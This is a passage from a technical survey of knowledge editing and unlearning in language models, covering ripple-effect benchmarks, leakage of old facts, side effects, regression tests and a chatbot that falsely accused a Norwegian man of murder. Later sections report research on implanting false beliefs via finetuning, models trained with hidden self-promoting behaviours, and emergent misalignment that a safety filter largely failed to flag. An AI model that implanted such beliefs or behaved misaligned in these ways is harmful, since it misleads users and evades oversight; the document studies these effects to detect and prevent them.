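All five models are old, but the main result has held up on some newer ones. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested four editing methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, both released in 2024, using the popular subjects from RippleEdits. On their own, the methods scored between 16.5% and 23.7% on logical generalization. On Llama, MEMIT changed the edited fact in 99.8% of cases but scored 18.6% on its logical consequences.

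Missing knowledge does not explain the failures. The benchmark takes its expected answers from Wikidata. Suppose an edit gives someone a new university, and the benchmark infers that person's location from Wikidata's entry for the university. If the model has learned that the university is in another city, it could draw the right conclusion from its own knowledge and still be marked wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore removed the questions whose intermediate facts the model could not supply, but for an improved version of MEMIT on Llama, logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%.

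Both models are small by current standards, so these scores may not carry over to the largest ones.

### Questions with several steps

MQuAKE, which Zexuan Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, tests longer chains of facts, with up to four steps per question. In one question, the model must name the country of origin of the sport associated with Galatasaray's head coach. If an edit has changed the coach, the model must identify the new coach's sport and then the country where it began.

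Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, report that ROME, which rewrites a model's weights, answered only 4.0% of the multi-hop questions correctly on Llama 3 8B and none on Qwen2.5 14B. They attribute this to the large number of edits, which destabilise the model. The 4.0% therefore reflects both failed propagation and general damage, and is not comparable with RippleEdits scores from edits made one at a time.

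The benchmark has other weaknesses:

- A single final answer does not reveal which step failed.
- The expected answers rest on Wikidata, so MQuAKE has the same problem with intermediate facts as RippleEdits.
- When a tester applies many edits together, an edit made for one question can change a fact that the answer to another question takes for granted.
- Scores depend heavily on wording. When Guo and colleagues added their own variants of the questions, which were longer, their best method fell from 53.1% to 27.9% on Llama.

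MQuAKE also mainly tests whether a model can chain facts together. It tests less well whether the model can apply rules, such as the one that implies Felix is Ana's half-brother.

### When the old fact can still be deduced

An edited model can give the new answer and still hold the facts needed to work out the old one. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) demonstrate this in *ThinkEval* with an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edited model may still answer that Harry belongs to Gryffindor and that Gryffindor is a house at Hogwarts.

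To find such paths, they had the unedited model reason step by step, extracted facts from its reasoning and built a graph, which people then corrected. They continued until they had 100 paths from Harry to Hogwarts. After the edit, they asked about each link separately. They measure how much of a path survives with *indirect fact recovery*:

recovery = Σᵢ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ ÷ Σᵢ 1 / √nᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of questions in path i. Rᵢ is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to their original answers before the edit, and R′ᵢ is the same product afterwards. The square roots give shorter paths more weight. If each original answer keeps 90% of its old probability, R′ᵢ is 0.9³, or 73%, of Rᵢ for a path of three questions and 0.9⁵, or 59%, for a path of five.

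After AlphaEdit changed the school in Llama 3 8B, the direct edit scored 100%, but 80 of the 100 paths remained active. Two-step paths scored 0.81 and five-step paths 0.40. One in five sampled answers to the direct question still named Hogwarts, which the usual efficacy score did not detect.

This seems to conflict with RippleEdits, where the model usually failed without giving the old answer, but the two tests cover different things. RippleEdits mostly tests consequences that should change, while many of the links in these paths are facts that the edit never targeted, including some that should stay the same. For example, if an edit changes where Harry studies, he should no longer be a member of Gryffindor, but Gryffindor should still be a Hogwarts house.

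The recovery score falls when any link breaks, so a method can get a better (lower) score by damaging true facts. Baser and colleagues therefore also measure preservation, which here means how well the model keeps surrounding facts about subjects other than the edited one. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on their full benchmark of 1,406 paths.

| Method | Direct edit | Recovery of old fact (lower is better) | Preservation |
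| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEdit | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.890 |
| MEMIT | 0.792 | 0.550 | 0.857 |
| PRUNE | 0.875 | 0.187 | 0.696 |
| ROME | 0.833 | 0.134 | 0.685 |

ROME and PRUNE, which both rewrite weights, leaked the least but also lost the most surrounding knowledge. Their recovery scores are probably low partly because they broke links that should have survived.

These paths also vary in strength. The researchers keep a path if it plausibly suggests the old fact, even if it doesn't prove it. Such a path may be harmless after an ordinary update, since someone who changes schools can keep friends at the old one. But an attacker may need only a good guess if the information is private or hazardous.

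### How editing and unlearning spread

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *KnowledgeSmith* that editing and unlearning tend to fail in opposite ways. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics into three levels. In one example, the broadest level covers what the DNA double helix is, the middle level how it changed molecular biology, and the lowest level when scientists discovered it. They changed facts at each level in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning.

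They also gave the models open-ended questions and sorted the failures.

| Type of failure | Editing | Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old knowledge remains | 20% | 35% |
| The change spreads too far | 35% | 15% |
| The model contradicts itself | 30% | 12% |
| Performance on unrelated tasks falls | 18% | 10% |

Editing more often altered related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning more often left the old knowledge in place. The researchers found a possible reason in the weights. Editing mostly turned existing directions in the weights towards new answers, which can also change related facts. Unlearning shrank some directions without reliably redirecting them.

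The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of models tested. Most of the measurements come from multiple-choice questions with four options, and many scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. After ten training examples, for instance, editing scored 25% on Llama 3 8B and unlearning scored 16.7%. The paper is also inconsistent about where editing spreads too far, naming the broader levels in its summary and the lower ones in its detailed results. The unlearning runs also trained models towards a replacement fact, so they may not represent methods that aim only to remove one.

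### Why consequences stay behind

A model may store a fact and its consequence separately. For example, it can learn both "Ana's mother is Bea" and "Ana's aunt is Ida" from text, without deriving the second from the first. Changing one may then leave the other unchanged, because ROME's formula doesn't account for logical relations between facts.

Dong and colleagues provide some evidence that storage is only part of the problem. They put the intermediate facts in the prompt, so that the model had to recall only the edited one. On Llama, the score on two-step questions rose from 33.2% to 68.4%, which suggests that much of the difficulty with these questions is in recalling and combining facts without writing them down. Logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%, so the model mostly failed on logical consequences even with the other facts in the prompt.

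The order of recall may explain some of the two-step failures. To answer "Who is the mother of the founder of Lark Books?", the model has to work out that the founder is Ana before it can look up her mother. A ROME edit acts in one layer, when that layer receives Ana's key. At the end of the words "Lark Books", the layer receives the publisher's key instead. If the model identifies Ana only in a later layer, the computation has already passed the edited layer, and any copy of the old fact in the remaining layers can still produce the old answer, Bea.

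Questions that start from Ana can fail for a different reason. The edit produces Cleo, but perhaps only after the layers that would normally retrieve Cleo's profession.

Spreading an edit over several layers helped only slightly in RippleEdits. On questions that reach the edited fact from another subject, MEMIT, which edits several layers, scored 39.1% on GPT-2 XL, compared with 37.7% for ROME, which edits one. The gain should have been considerably larger if order were the whole explanation.

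### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that would predict which consequences follow an edit. They compared the gradients of two facts, which show how each weight affects the probability of each answer. If question qₓ has answer aₓ and a related question q_y has answer a_y, their measure is

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y)).

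The cosine is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A short calculation shows why this should matter. If training takes a small step of size η to make the first answer more probable, the probability of the second changes by about

η ∇P(aₓ | qₓ) · ∇P(a_y | q_y).

When the gradients are at right angles, this product is zero, so training on one fact has almost no effect on the other. The calculation is only a rough guide for ROME and MEMIT because they don't take ordinary training steps.

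The researchers edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with both methods. The correlation between the similarity and how well the consequences changed with the fact reached 0.85. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

Gradient similarity does not depend on logic, which helps explain three odd failures. The example edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

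- **Negation.** The models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The statement and its denial had very similar gradients, so raising the probability of "Syria" in one raised it in the other.
- **Over-spreading.** Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, a model might answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edited fact's than the gradient for "Arabic" was.
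- **Other languages.** In a model trained on Chinese and English, an edit in one language seldom changed the answer in the other. The similarity was mostly near zero.

High similarity therefore predicts that a change will spread, but not that the result will be correct. Qin and colleagues also say they have shown a correlation, not a cause. Their results fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and failed edits, and a gap between clusters can raise a correlation. Later work on GPT-J tested five editing methods and found that, for most of them, consequences again followed more often when gradients were similar.

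### Editing the consequences as well

If an edit does not spread by itself, one can edit its consequences too. ChainEdit, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

1. It searches Wikidata for chains of relations that often connect the same two entities as a single relation. For example, a person's mother is often the spouse of that person's father. The search produced 3,120 candidate rules.
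2. It asks the language model whether each rule is generally true. The final set has about 180 rules.
3. When someone edits a fact, it finds the matching rules and has the model fill in the missing names. If Alice's father becomes Carol, it asks for Carol's spouse and gets "Mary".
4. It edits the original fact and the new one, that Alice's mother is Mary, together.

On Llama 3 8B, ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7% and LoRA finetuning's from 23.7% to 65.7%. MEMIT's success on the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because it handles several edits to one subject badly. An improved version that merges such edits brought it back up to 98.2%.

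The gain is less general than it looks because the researchers searched for rules about the same relations that RippleEdits tests, and because rules that are usually true can introduce errors. For example, the counterpart of the rule above says that a mother's husband is her child's father. Under that rule, changing Ana's mother to Cleo would also replace Ana's father, Emil, with Cleo's husband, if she has one. ChainEdit can represent alternative outcomes, but somebody still has to choose between them. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially with the number of rules.

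### Planning what changes and what stays

Editing a whole family of related facts creates a new difficulty, since each edit may disturb the others as well as facts that should stay the same. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, try to solve this by planning all the edits together. Their method, JNO, lists facts to change and facts to keep. It then searches for a set of values vᵢ, one for each fact to change, that minimises

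Σᵢ −log P(oᵢ* | vᵢ) + α Σᵢ (1 + dᵢ) ‖vᵢ − Wkᵢ‖² + β Σᵢ<ⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖².

W, k and v have the same meaning as in ROME, and each term has its own purpose:

- The first makes each new answer oᵢ* probable.
- The second limits how far each value moves. The limit is tighter when dᵢ is large, meaning that the fact's key is similar to the key of a fact to keep.
- The third discourages very different values for facts with similar keys, which one matrix can't easily produce. The weight sᵢⱼ grows as two keys get closer.

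Before changing the weights, JNO checks whether the planned values would still produce the right answers. JNO rejects the edit if the plan fails for the main fact or for more than one consequence. Accepted plans go to a procedure like AlphaEdit's, which rewrites the weights.

On Llama 3 8B, JNO scored 72.1% on logical generalization, and the best competing method scored 63.1%. The paper reports this 9-point difference as a 14.3% improvement, which is relative. JNO also kept more of the facts that should have stayed the same, but scored about 3 points lower on the original edit. Without the check that rejects edits, JNO still scored 66.4%, so the check accounts for only some of the gain.

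These scores can't be compared with the much lower ones from ChainEdit's tests. In the JNO experiments, every competing method also edited the listed consequences, so even ROME reached 53.8% on logical generalization. The experiments mainly show which method best carries out a list of related edits. The researchers acknowledge that a finite list can't guarantee the right answer for other consequences, and suggest leaving some consequences out of the edits to test this.

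### Writing the consequences into documents

In synthetic document finetuning, the universe context states some of a claim's consequences, and the generated documents add others in many settings. This may explain why Slocum and colleagues' models used implanted claims in related tasks.

A developer who uses this method doesn't need a formal rule for every consequence, because the model writing the documents can supply the consequences. But the trained model still has to infer any consequence that no document mentions. If it scores well on related tasks, a tester can't tell whether it inferred the consequences or learned them from the documents without checking which ones the documents contain. Leaving some out on purpose would be a simple way to test how far the model extends the belief by itself.

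A belief can also spread too far, which is why Slocum and colleagues added tags and ordinary web pages to the training.

### Working out the consequences when someone asks

The other option is to store only the correction and derive its consequences when a question needs them. *EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph of the facts that an edit may affect and generates rules to limit how far the change spreads. A larger model teaches a smaller one to plan the steps of an answer, and the graph guides that plan. The researchers report better results than earlier methods on MQuAKE and RippleEdits. The method could still miss a consequence that isn't in the graph.

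Guo and colleagues' Tree of Editing doesn't need a list of consequences. It keeps the corrections in a searchable store and breaks each question into smaller ones. The model answers each smaller question, and the software retrieves the closest correction. A separate small model then judges whether the answer and the correction are related. If they are, the method uses the correction; otherwise it keeps the model's answer.

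A mistake at one step can make all the later steps wrong. Suppose a model is asked which country the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* came from. It may first name the author as Mozart. If the store then returns a correction about the author of *The Little Prince* and the software wrongly treats it as relevant, the next question will be about Saint-Exupéry, and the final answer will be France. Tree of Editing therefore tries three smaller questions at each point, scores the results and continues from the best two. This limits each level to six questions, compared with 243 at the fifth level of a full tree.

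On MQuAKE, the tree-based method answered 53.1% of the questions correctly with Llama 3 8B and 60.8% with GPT-4o. A simpler method that also retrieves corrections scored 48.3% and 58.7%, and it slightly outperformed the tree-based method with GPT-4o mini. Most of the advantage over weight editing therefore seems to come from looking up corrections and reasoning from them rather than from exploring several paths.

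Of these remedies, reasoning at answer time has the best chance of reaching consequences that nobody listed. The model still has to retrieve the right correction, and the reasoning adds computation to every question. The old fact also stays in the weights, so it can resurface in a task that doesn't trigger the lookup. Luo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning can help an edit generalise but may also bring out more of the knowledge that unlearning was supposed to remove.

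## Checking what else the change has damaged

An edit can have all the right consequences and still harm the model. After an edit changes Ana's mother to Cleo, the model should still give Ana's correct date of birth, describe what pilots do and answer politely when someone asks for a recipe. The damage can affect other facts about the same subject, neighbouring topics or unrelated behaviour, and a test designed for one kind of damage usually misses the others.

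### Facts close to the edit

The usual specificity score uses prompts about other subjects that don't mention the edited one, but a user may bring up both in the same conversation. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre before "Obama was born in", the edited model completed the sentence with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more probable. The researchers call this the problem of "loud facts".

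To measure it, they built CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of CounterFact's questions about other subjects. If an edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt first states this and then asks for Montesquieu's native language. The model should still assign French a higher probability than English. The table gives the share of such questions that GPT-J got right after a single edit.

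| Method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 83% | 63% |
| Finetuning with a limit on each weight's change | 79% | 54% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The damage from an edit is therefore measured against the unedited model in the same column. On CounterFact+, this difference rises from 4 points to 30 for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and only from 4 to 9 for finetuning. The increase is probably larger for ROME and MEMIT because they attach a strong signal for the new answer to the subject's name, and attention can copy that signal to later parts of the prompt.

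This score compares only two answers, so it misses an edit that makes "Vatican" too probable. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities of all possible next tokens, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P\*(w)).

P(w) is the probability of token w before the edit, P\*(w) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the edit leaves these probabilities unchanged. Adding the edited statement to the prompt made the divergence about five times as large for ROME and eleven times as large for MEMIT, but only 1.6 times as large for finetuning. The models are old and small, but the test is easy to repeat on a newer one.

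Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, studied which facts an edit damages most. They trained GPT-2-type models only on invented facts about 200 entities and 50 relations, so they knew everything each model had learned. They then edited the models with ROME. The models kept their answers for at least 99% of the facts that had the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject, but for only 17% to 57% of those that had the same subject but a different relation. Deeper models lost more of these same-subject facts.

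CounterFact's specificity score does not detect this damage. Comparing only the probabilities of the original and inserted answers would also hide much of it. In one 12-layer model, the original answer remained more probable than the inserted one for 82% of the same-subject facts, but it was the model's top answer for only 25%. For more than half of these facts, some third answer must have ranked first.

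The damage also depends on the subject of the edit. In some of the models, a few entities had many connections and most had few, as in real-world knowledge. Editing the well-connected entities in these models did more damage, perhaps partly because more facts shared the edited subject. This pattern did not appear when the connections were spread evenly. Takahashi and colleagues also report that facts are more vulnerable if their relation resembles the edited one, or if the model represents many possible answers in similar ways. An edit to a head of state therefore needs a longer list of checks than an edit to an obscure novelist such as Ana.

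### Damage at increasing distance

Someone who removes a whole subject, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, has no short list of related triples to check. Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measure how the damage changes with distance from the removed subject. They start with the knowledge-delta, the loss of accuracy on a topic c:

Δ(c) = U(before, c) − U(after, c).

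U is the share of questions about the topic that the model answers correctly. If accuracy on influenza falls from 80% to 60%, the knowledge-delta is 20 points. The ripple curve gives the average for each distance x:

R(x) = average of Δ(c) over all topics c at distance x from the target.

The curve should be high at the target and close to zero far away. How quickly it should fall in between depends on the purpose. A developer removing weapons knowledge might accept some loss in virology but not in genetics.

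Rinberg and colleagues built their benchmark from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They took the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test that stands in for hazardous knowledge. A language model named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 seed topics.
2. For each seed topic, a search system ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar text. An article's rank is its distance.
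3. A language model extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them. This produced 352,961 different questions.
4. They put the questions to a model before and after unlearning and compared its accuracy at each distance.

For the influenza B virus, the ten closest articles include some on other influenza viruses. Rhinoviruses appear between ranks 50 and 100, and general topics such as herd immunity between 250 and 500. Beyond 500, the list includes database software and films. When crowd workers picked the closer of two topics, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one topic was very close and the other distant. When both topics were distant, agreement fell to about chance. The ranking is therefore meaningful for broad bands of distance but not for small differences in rank.

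The researchers compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: GradDiff, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, ELM, RR, TAR and PB&J. All of them reduced accuracy most on the closest topics, and some loss remained beyond rank 50. GradDiff and TAR lowered accuracy on the closest topics by more than 25%, and the loss persisted at every distance. RR and PB&J reduced accuracy less on close topics and barely affected distant ones. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. In general, methods that removed more near the target also did more damage far from it.

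Further tests of ELM on Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models gave nearly the same curve as on Llama, so the curve's shape seems to depend more on the method than on the model. RMU's damage grew steadily as training continued, whereas ELM's accuracy fell at first and then partly recovered.

Some of the damage at long distances may be an artefact. The lists for different seed topics overlap, so each question appears at about eight distances on average. An article ranked 600th for one seed may rank fifth for another, and the benchmark counts the damage at both distances.

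The answer key is also uneven, with B or C correct for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this does not affect comparisons between models that answer the same questions. But the imbalance could affect them if unlearning made a model favour one letter. A model that always chose C would score 44%, and one that always chose A would score 10%.

### Losses that an average hides

Developers often check for damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. An average over so many subjects can hide a severe loss in one of them. The numbers in this table are invented.

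| Subject | Questions | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology | 100 | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| Other biology | 900 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| Everything else | 9,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| All questions | 10,000 | 71.0% | 69.8% | 1.2 points |

The overall loss is the average of the separate losses, weighted by the number of questions:

0.01 × 50 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.90 × 0 = 1.22 points.

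A developer who looked only at the bottom row would think the model was almost undamaged, although it had lost most of its knowledge of virology.

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) found this pattern in real models in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They tested boundary knowledge, which is safe expert knowledge close to the material a model should lose. They used GPT-5.2 to sort WMDP's biology questions into 25 categories and write four harmless questions for each, then did the same for cybersecurity. The table shows the biology results for Zephyr-7B.

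| Method | Hazardous questions | All of MMLU | Biology in MMLU | Boundary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No unlearning | 65.9% | 58.7% | 72.0% | 98.0% |
| RMU | 31.7% | 57.6% | 69.2% | 47.0% |
| ELM | 26.6% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 42.3% | 37.4% | 26.0% |
| SimNPO | 45.6% | 47.4% | 60.1% | 67.0% |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 52.7% | 57.7% | 36.0% |

MMLU shows little of the damage RMU does. RMU lowers scores by 1 point on MMLU and 3 on its biology questions, but by 51 on the boundary questions. SimNPO keeps the most boundary knowledge but leaves more of the hazardous knowledge. A similar gap between the two tests appears in cybersecurity, where ELM lowered a Llama model's score by 6 points on MMLU and 59 on the boundary questions.

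With only 100 questions per field, each boundary score has a margin of error of up to about 10 points, which is far too small to explain such losses. The quality of the questions is a greater concern. A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. The original Zephyr also got 98% of these supposedly expert biology questions right, compared with 72% of MMLU's school and college ones. Some of the biology questions in the boundary test may therefore be easy to guess from the wording of the options. The results clearly show damage near the target, but the size of the loss in expert knowledge is less certain.

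### Damage from many edits

Edits that are harmless individually can ruin a model when they accumulate. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, measured the damage after 1, 50 and 200 edits using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the change in perplexity on randomly chosen facts unrelated to the edited ones.

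| Method | 1 edit | 50 edits | 200 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finetuning | 5.1 | 22.6 | 24.8 |
| Finetuning with a limit on each weight's change | 6.6 | 7.2 | 2.7 |
| MEND | 1.5 | 45.0 | 150.1 |
| ROME | 6.3 | 665.5 | 244.4 |
| MEMIT | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

ROME had severely damaged the model by 50 edits, while MEMIT had done little damage even by 200. ROME's lower perplexity at 200 edits does not mean the model had recovered, because differences in perplexity mean little once a model predicts text this badly.

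The damage may build up because, under ROME's formula, each edit also shifts unrelated values in proportion to s, the overlap between keys. Suppose s is typically 0.02 in size and all edits make changes of similar size. If the changes to an unrelated value point in random directions, their total after n edits is about 0.02 × √n times the size of one edit. That is 0.14 after 50 edits and 1 after 2,500, when the unrelated value has moved as far as a deliberate edit would move it. If the changes all point in the same direction, the total is 0.02 × n, which reaches 1 after only 50 edits.

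Later edits can also add to the damage. ROME calculates each correction from the current weights, so if earlier edits have disturbed those weights, the next correction may have to be larger. The norm of the weight matrix, a measure of its overall size, can then grow until the layer's output far outweighs the other layers' contributions. This would produce a gradual decline followed by a sudden collapse. Wang and colleagues took measurements too far apart to confirm that pattern.

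Takahashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single edit made a model collapse and lose its ability to do other tasks. The choice of fact may therefore matter more than the number of edits, and an average over many edits can hide the few that do serious harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one randomly chosen edit by limited finetuning raised perplexity on directly connected facts by 100.8, whereas 50 edits raised it by 18.9.

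Newer methods postpone the damage but don't prevent it. Even AlphaEdit's protection weakened after about 5,000 edits in tests by Suresh and Hariharan. Wang and colleagues propose repairing the model afterwards by finding the facts whose perplexity has risen most and training on them again. After 200 random edits, retraining on the five worst-affected facts reduced the change on unconnected facts to 1.2, compared with 4.1 for MEMIT. This method needs a collection of facts to check, and it can't detect damage to skills the collection doesn't test.

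### Training a model to assert what it disbelieves

Even if a model keeps its knowledge, an edit can change how it responds to people. Finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking falsehoods can have the same effect if the model still represents them as false.

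They first trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more clearly wrong the answers were, the more misaligned the model became. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest mistakes to over 60% with the most absurd ones.

A second experiment was closer to knowledge editing. The researchers chose 12 facts that the model firmly believed, including the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership. For each one, they had the model answer everyday questions under three sets of instructions:

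- **True:** answer according to the real outcome, that Britain voted to leave.
- **Instructed-false:** answer incorrectly, on the basis that Britain voted to remain, and never admit that this is false.
- **Immersive-false:** answer from a description of a world in which Britain voted to remain, including what happened next, and treat this as certain.

They removed the instructions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set of questions and answers. All the models trained on false answers then asserted the false claim. The researchers used a linear probe to measure how much belief in the truth survived:

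surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

The instructed-false models that still represented the truth more strongly were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. The 0.96 figure appears to exclude a claim about Pluto, for which the model was more misaligned than its remaining belief in the truth predicted. The immersive version produced less misalignment than the instructed one for 11 of the 12 facts.

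Neither screening the training data nor testing general knowledge would have revealed the problem. Llama Guard, a safety filter, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, although it flagged most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. The researchers checked MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, for two of the facts, and the scores stayed within about a point of the original.

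The correlation does not prove that disbelief causes the misalignment. Answers from a model told to be wrong may differ in tone from answers written to fit a coherent story, and the trained model may pick up that tone. The researchers tested only LoRA finetuning on questions and answers, so nobody yet knows whether ROME or SDF has the same effect.

If their explanation is right, even a true correction carries some risk, because news of an event after training can contradict what a model has learned, just as a falsehood can. Explaining how the change happened and what followed would then be safer than training the model to repeat the new answer. A tester should also check whether the model believes the correction, since all the misaligned models gave the answer they had learned in training.

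### Confusing real things with invented ones

SDF supplies a coherent story, but its documents often mention invented companies, people or products as if they were real, and the model may start treating other invented things as real too. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this reality drift. They ask the model whether something is real or fictional and measure the probability of "real". Their separation score is the average probability for real things minus the average for invented ones.

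The largest effects appeared in models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as promoting themselves. Before SDF, Qwen3-14B assigned a 1% probability to Harry Potter being real and 3% to the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, being real. Afterwards the probabilities were 55% and 53%, although the training had nothing to do with either.

Ordinary false facts caused less drift, as the table shows for five claims implanted in the same model. The capability score combines tests of science and general knowledge with tests of following instructions and using software tools. The last column measures how consistently the model prefers one thing to another across many pairs, with 0 meaning its choices are no more consistent than coin tosses. All scores are out of 100.

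| Model | Belief in the false facts | Capability | Separation of real and made-up | Consistency of preferences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| After SDF | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| After SDF, stopped earlier | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| After grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

Grafting is the remedy that Nutter and colleagues propose. SDF normally changes the finished assistant. Grafting instead runs SDF on the pretrained model from which the developer made the assistant, records how the weights change, and adds the same change to the assistant:

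grafted weights = assistant weights + change learned on the pretrained model.

The third row of the table is the fairest comparison, because its SDF model has about the same level of belief as the grafted one. The grafted model did much better on every measure of damage, so its advantage doesn't come simply from weaker belief in the claims. Grafting needs the weights of the pretrained model, which some developers do not release.

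The tag that Slocum and colleagues put before each document also helps. In the models with hidden behaviours, it cut the average probability that made-up things were real from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were supposed to teach.

Ordinary knowledge tests can miss reality drift. The single-fact SDF models that Sutradhar and Roger tested showed this drift, but the models' scores hardly changed on a graduate-level science test, a set of school mathematics problems and MMLU.

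Finetuning can also make a model worse at following instructions about format. The capability score used by Nutter and colleagues includes IFEval, which tests whether answers meet requirements such as a set length or format, and tasks that require commands in an exact format. The 15-point fall after SDF may partly reflect such faults, but we can't tell how much from a combined score. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues reported IFEval separately for two facts. Models trained on the instructed-false answers scored five to eight points lower than those trained on the true answers, though their general knowledge was intact.

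Combining capability tests into one score can also hide a near-total failure. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues applied SDF to all the weights of an assistant they had trained themselves. Its average score for knowledge, instruction-following and tool use stayed at 38%, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 82% to 3%.

### A minimum set of regression tests

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. They should compare the changed model with the original. If the change involved finetuning, they should also compare it with a control model trained the same way on true or neutral material, which helps separate the effect of the new claim from the effect of further training.

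The number of questions limits how small a loss a test can detect. For a score near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of questions. That is 10 percentage points with 100 questions and about 3 with 1,000.

| Test | Damage it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for other facts about the edited subject, and grade the whole answer | Lost or altered facts that a comparison of two answers would miss |
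| State the edited fact, then ask about other subjects | Loud facts |
| Ask about safe topics at several distances from the change | Loss of neighbouring knowledge |
| Run a general exam and report each subject separately | A severe loss in one field |
| Run mathematics, instruction-following and tool-use tests separately | Lost skills and formatting faults |
| Measure perplexity on ordinary text | General damage, especially after many edits |
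| Ask whether a mixture of real, fictional and newly invented things exist | Reality drift |
| Ask open questions unrelated to the edit, and check the answers for harmful or hostile content | Emergent misalignment |

Any change to the weights needs all eight tests, while a single correction in the prompt needs mainly the first two. When a developer makes edits in batches, each batch should pass the tests before the next one begins. A developer who saves a copy of the weights after each successful batch will lose only the latest edits if the model collapses.

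## Correcting false statements made by a public chatbot

The methods described so far require access to the weights or the prompt. Someone who finds a public chatbot's false statement about them has access to neither, and can only complain to the provider. The provider has to work out where the falsehood comes from and choose a remedy. In Europe, data protection law limits which requests the provider may refuse.

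### A complaint about an invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, but nobody has ever accused him of a crime. He complained to OpenAI and got a template reply.

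In March 2025, noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint about Holmen's case with Norway's data protection authority. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model so that it would give accurate answers about him (noyb, 2025). By then OpenAI had released a model that could search the web, and heise online reported in *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* that ChatGPT no longer told the story.

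An outsider can't easily check whether such a falsehood is gone. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that it is gone, because a chatbot's answers vary. If a model invents a crime in 1% of its answers about someone, a tester who asks 100 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 attempts.

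### Finding the source of the falsehood

The right remedy depends on how the falsehood got into the answer:

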